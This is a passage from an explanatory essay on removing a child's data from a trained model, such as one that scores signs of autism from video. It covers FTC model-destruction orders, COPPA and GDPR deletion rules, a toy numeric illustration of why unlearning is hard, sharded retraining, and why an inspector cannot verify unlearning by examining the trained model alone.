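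One reason to make a company destroy a model is that a fine alone can leave it better off for having broken the law. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, made this argument about Everalbum, pointing out that earlier settlements had let companies keep algorithms whose value came largely from ill-gotten data. Companies can fairly object that destroying a whole model is a blunt remedy. If a company illegally collected clips of 200 out of 10,000 children, the families of the other 9,800 lose a tool that they helped to build lawfully.

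These orders do little to help a parent who gave valid consent and later withdraws it. Under COPPA, the parent can have the girl's personal information deleted, but the rule defines deletion as making information impossible to retrieve in the normal course of business. A trained model that cannot reproduce her video may not contain "information" in that sense. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make the earlier training unlawful. The EU's data protection authorities said in a December 2024 joint opinion that some models contain personal data, because users can extract it. They added that a regulator can order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model if milder measures are not enough.

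### Why one child is hard to remove from a model

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples without building the whole model again. It is difficult because each step of training starts from the result of the last one:

new value = old value + step size × correction suggested by the next example

A toy model might consist of a single number that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training example. The girl's example is 1, and the next two children's are 0.2 and 0.4. The number moves to 0.5, then 0.35, then 0.375. Without her example, it would have moved to 0.1 and then 0.25.

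Her example originally added 0.5, but subtracting 0.5 from the final 0.375 gives −0.125, which is badly wrong because the later children's corrections depended on hers. Her remaining influence is 0.125, so in this toy model subtracting 0.125 gives the right answer, 0.25. A real network has millions or billions of numbers that affect one another, and nobody has a comparably simple formula for undoing one example exactly.

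The certain way to remove a child's data from a trained model is to retrain the model without it. This may take little computing for a small classifier that uses 30 behaviour scores, but it can take a great deal for a large vision-language model. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed reducing the computing needed by splitting the training data into separate groups, training a model on each, and combining the models' outputs. If 10,000 children were divided into 20 groups of 500, removing one child would mean retraining one model on a twentieth of the data.

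The saving shrinks as more families withdraw. If 20 randomly chosen children left at once, they would on average affect about 13 of the 20 groups. Training on smaller groups also makes the models weaker, particularly for uncommon conditions. If 3% of the children were autistic, each model would learn from only about 15 autistic children.

Retraining also conflicts with the limits on storage. To retrain the model without the girl's data, the company needs the other 9,999 children's data, which it might otherwise have had to delete. It also needs to keep a record of which files belong to which child, which is the link that de-identification is meant to remove. A company could reduce this conflict by deciding in advance how long it will accept withdrawals, retraining once at the end of that period, and then deleting the data. Parents would have to know the deadline before they agreed.

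Faster methods estimate what the model would be like if it had not been trained on an example, then adjust it directly. They can work well for simple models, but for large networks the result is usually approximate and hard to check. In 2022, Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed that different training data can produce the same model, so an inspector cannot prove that a company has removed a child's data by examining the trained model alone. The inspector would also need to audit the training process.

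Even perfect unlearning would remove only what the model had learned from the girl. The model could still recognise signs of autism using what it had learned from the other children, so it could give her much the same score the next time somebody filmed her.
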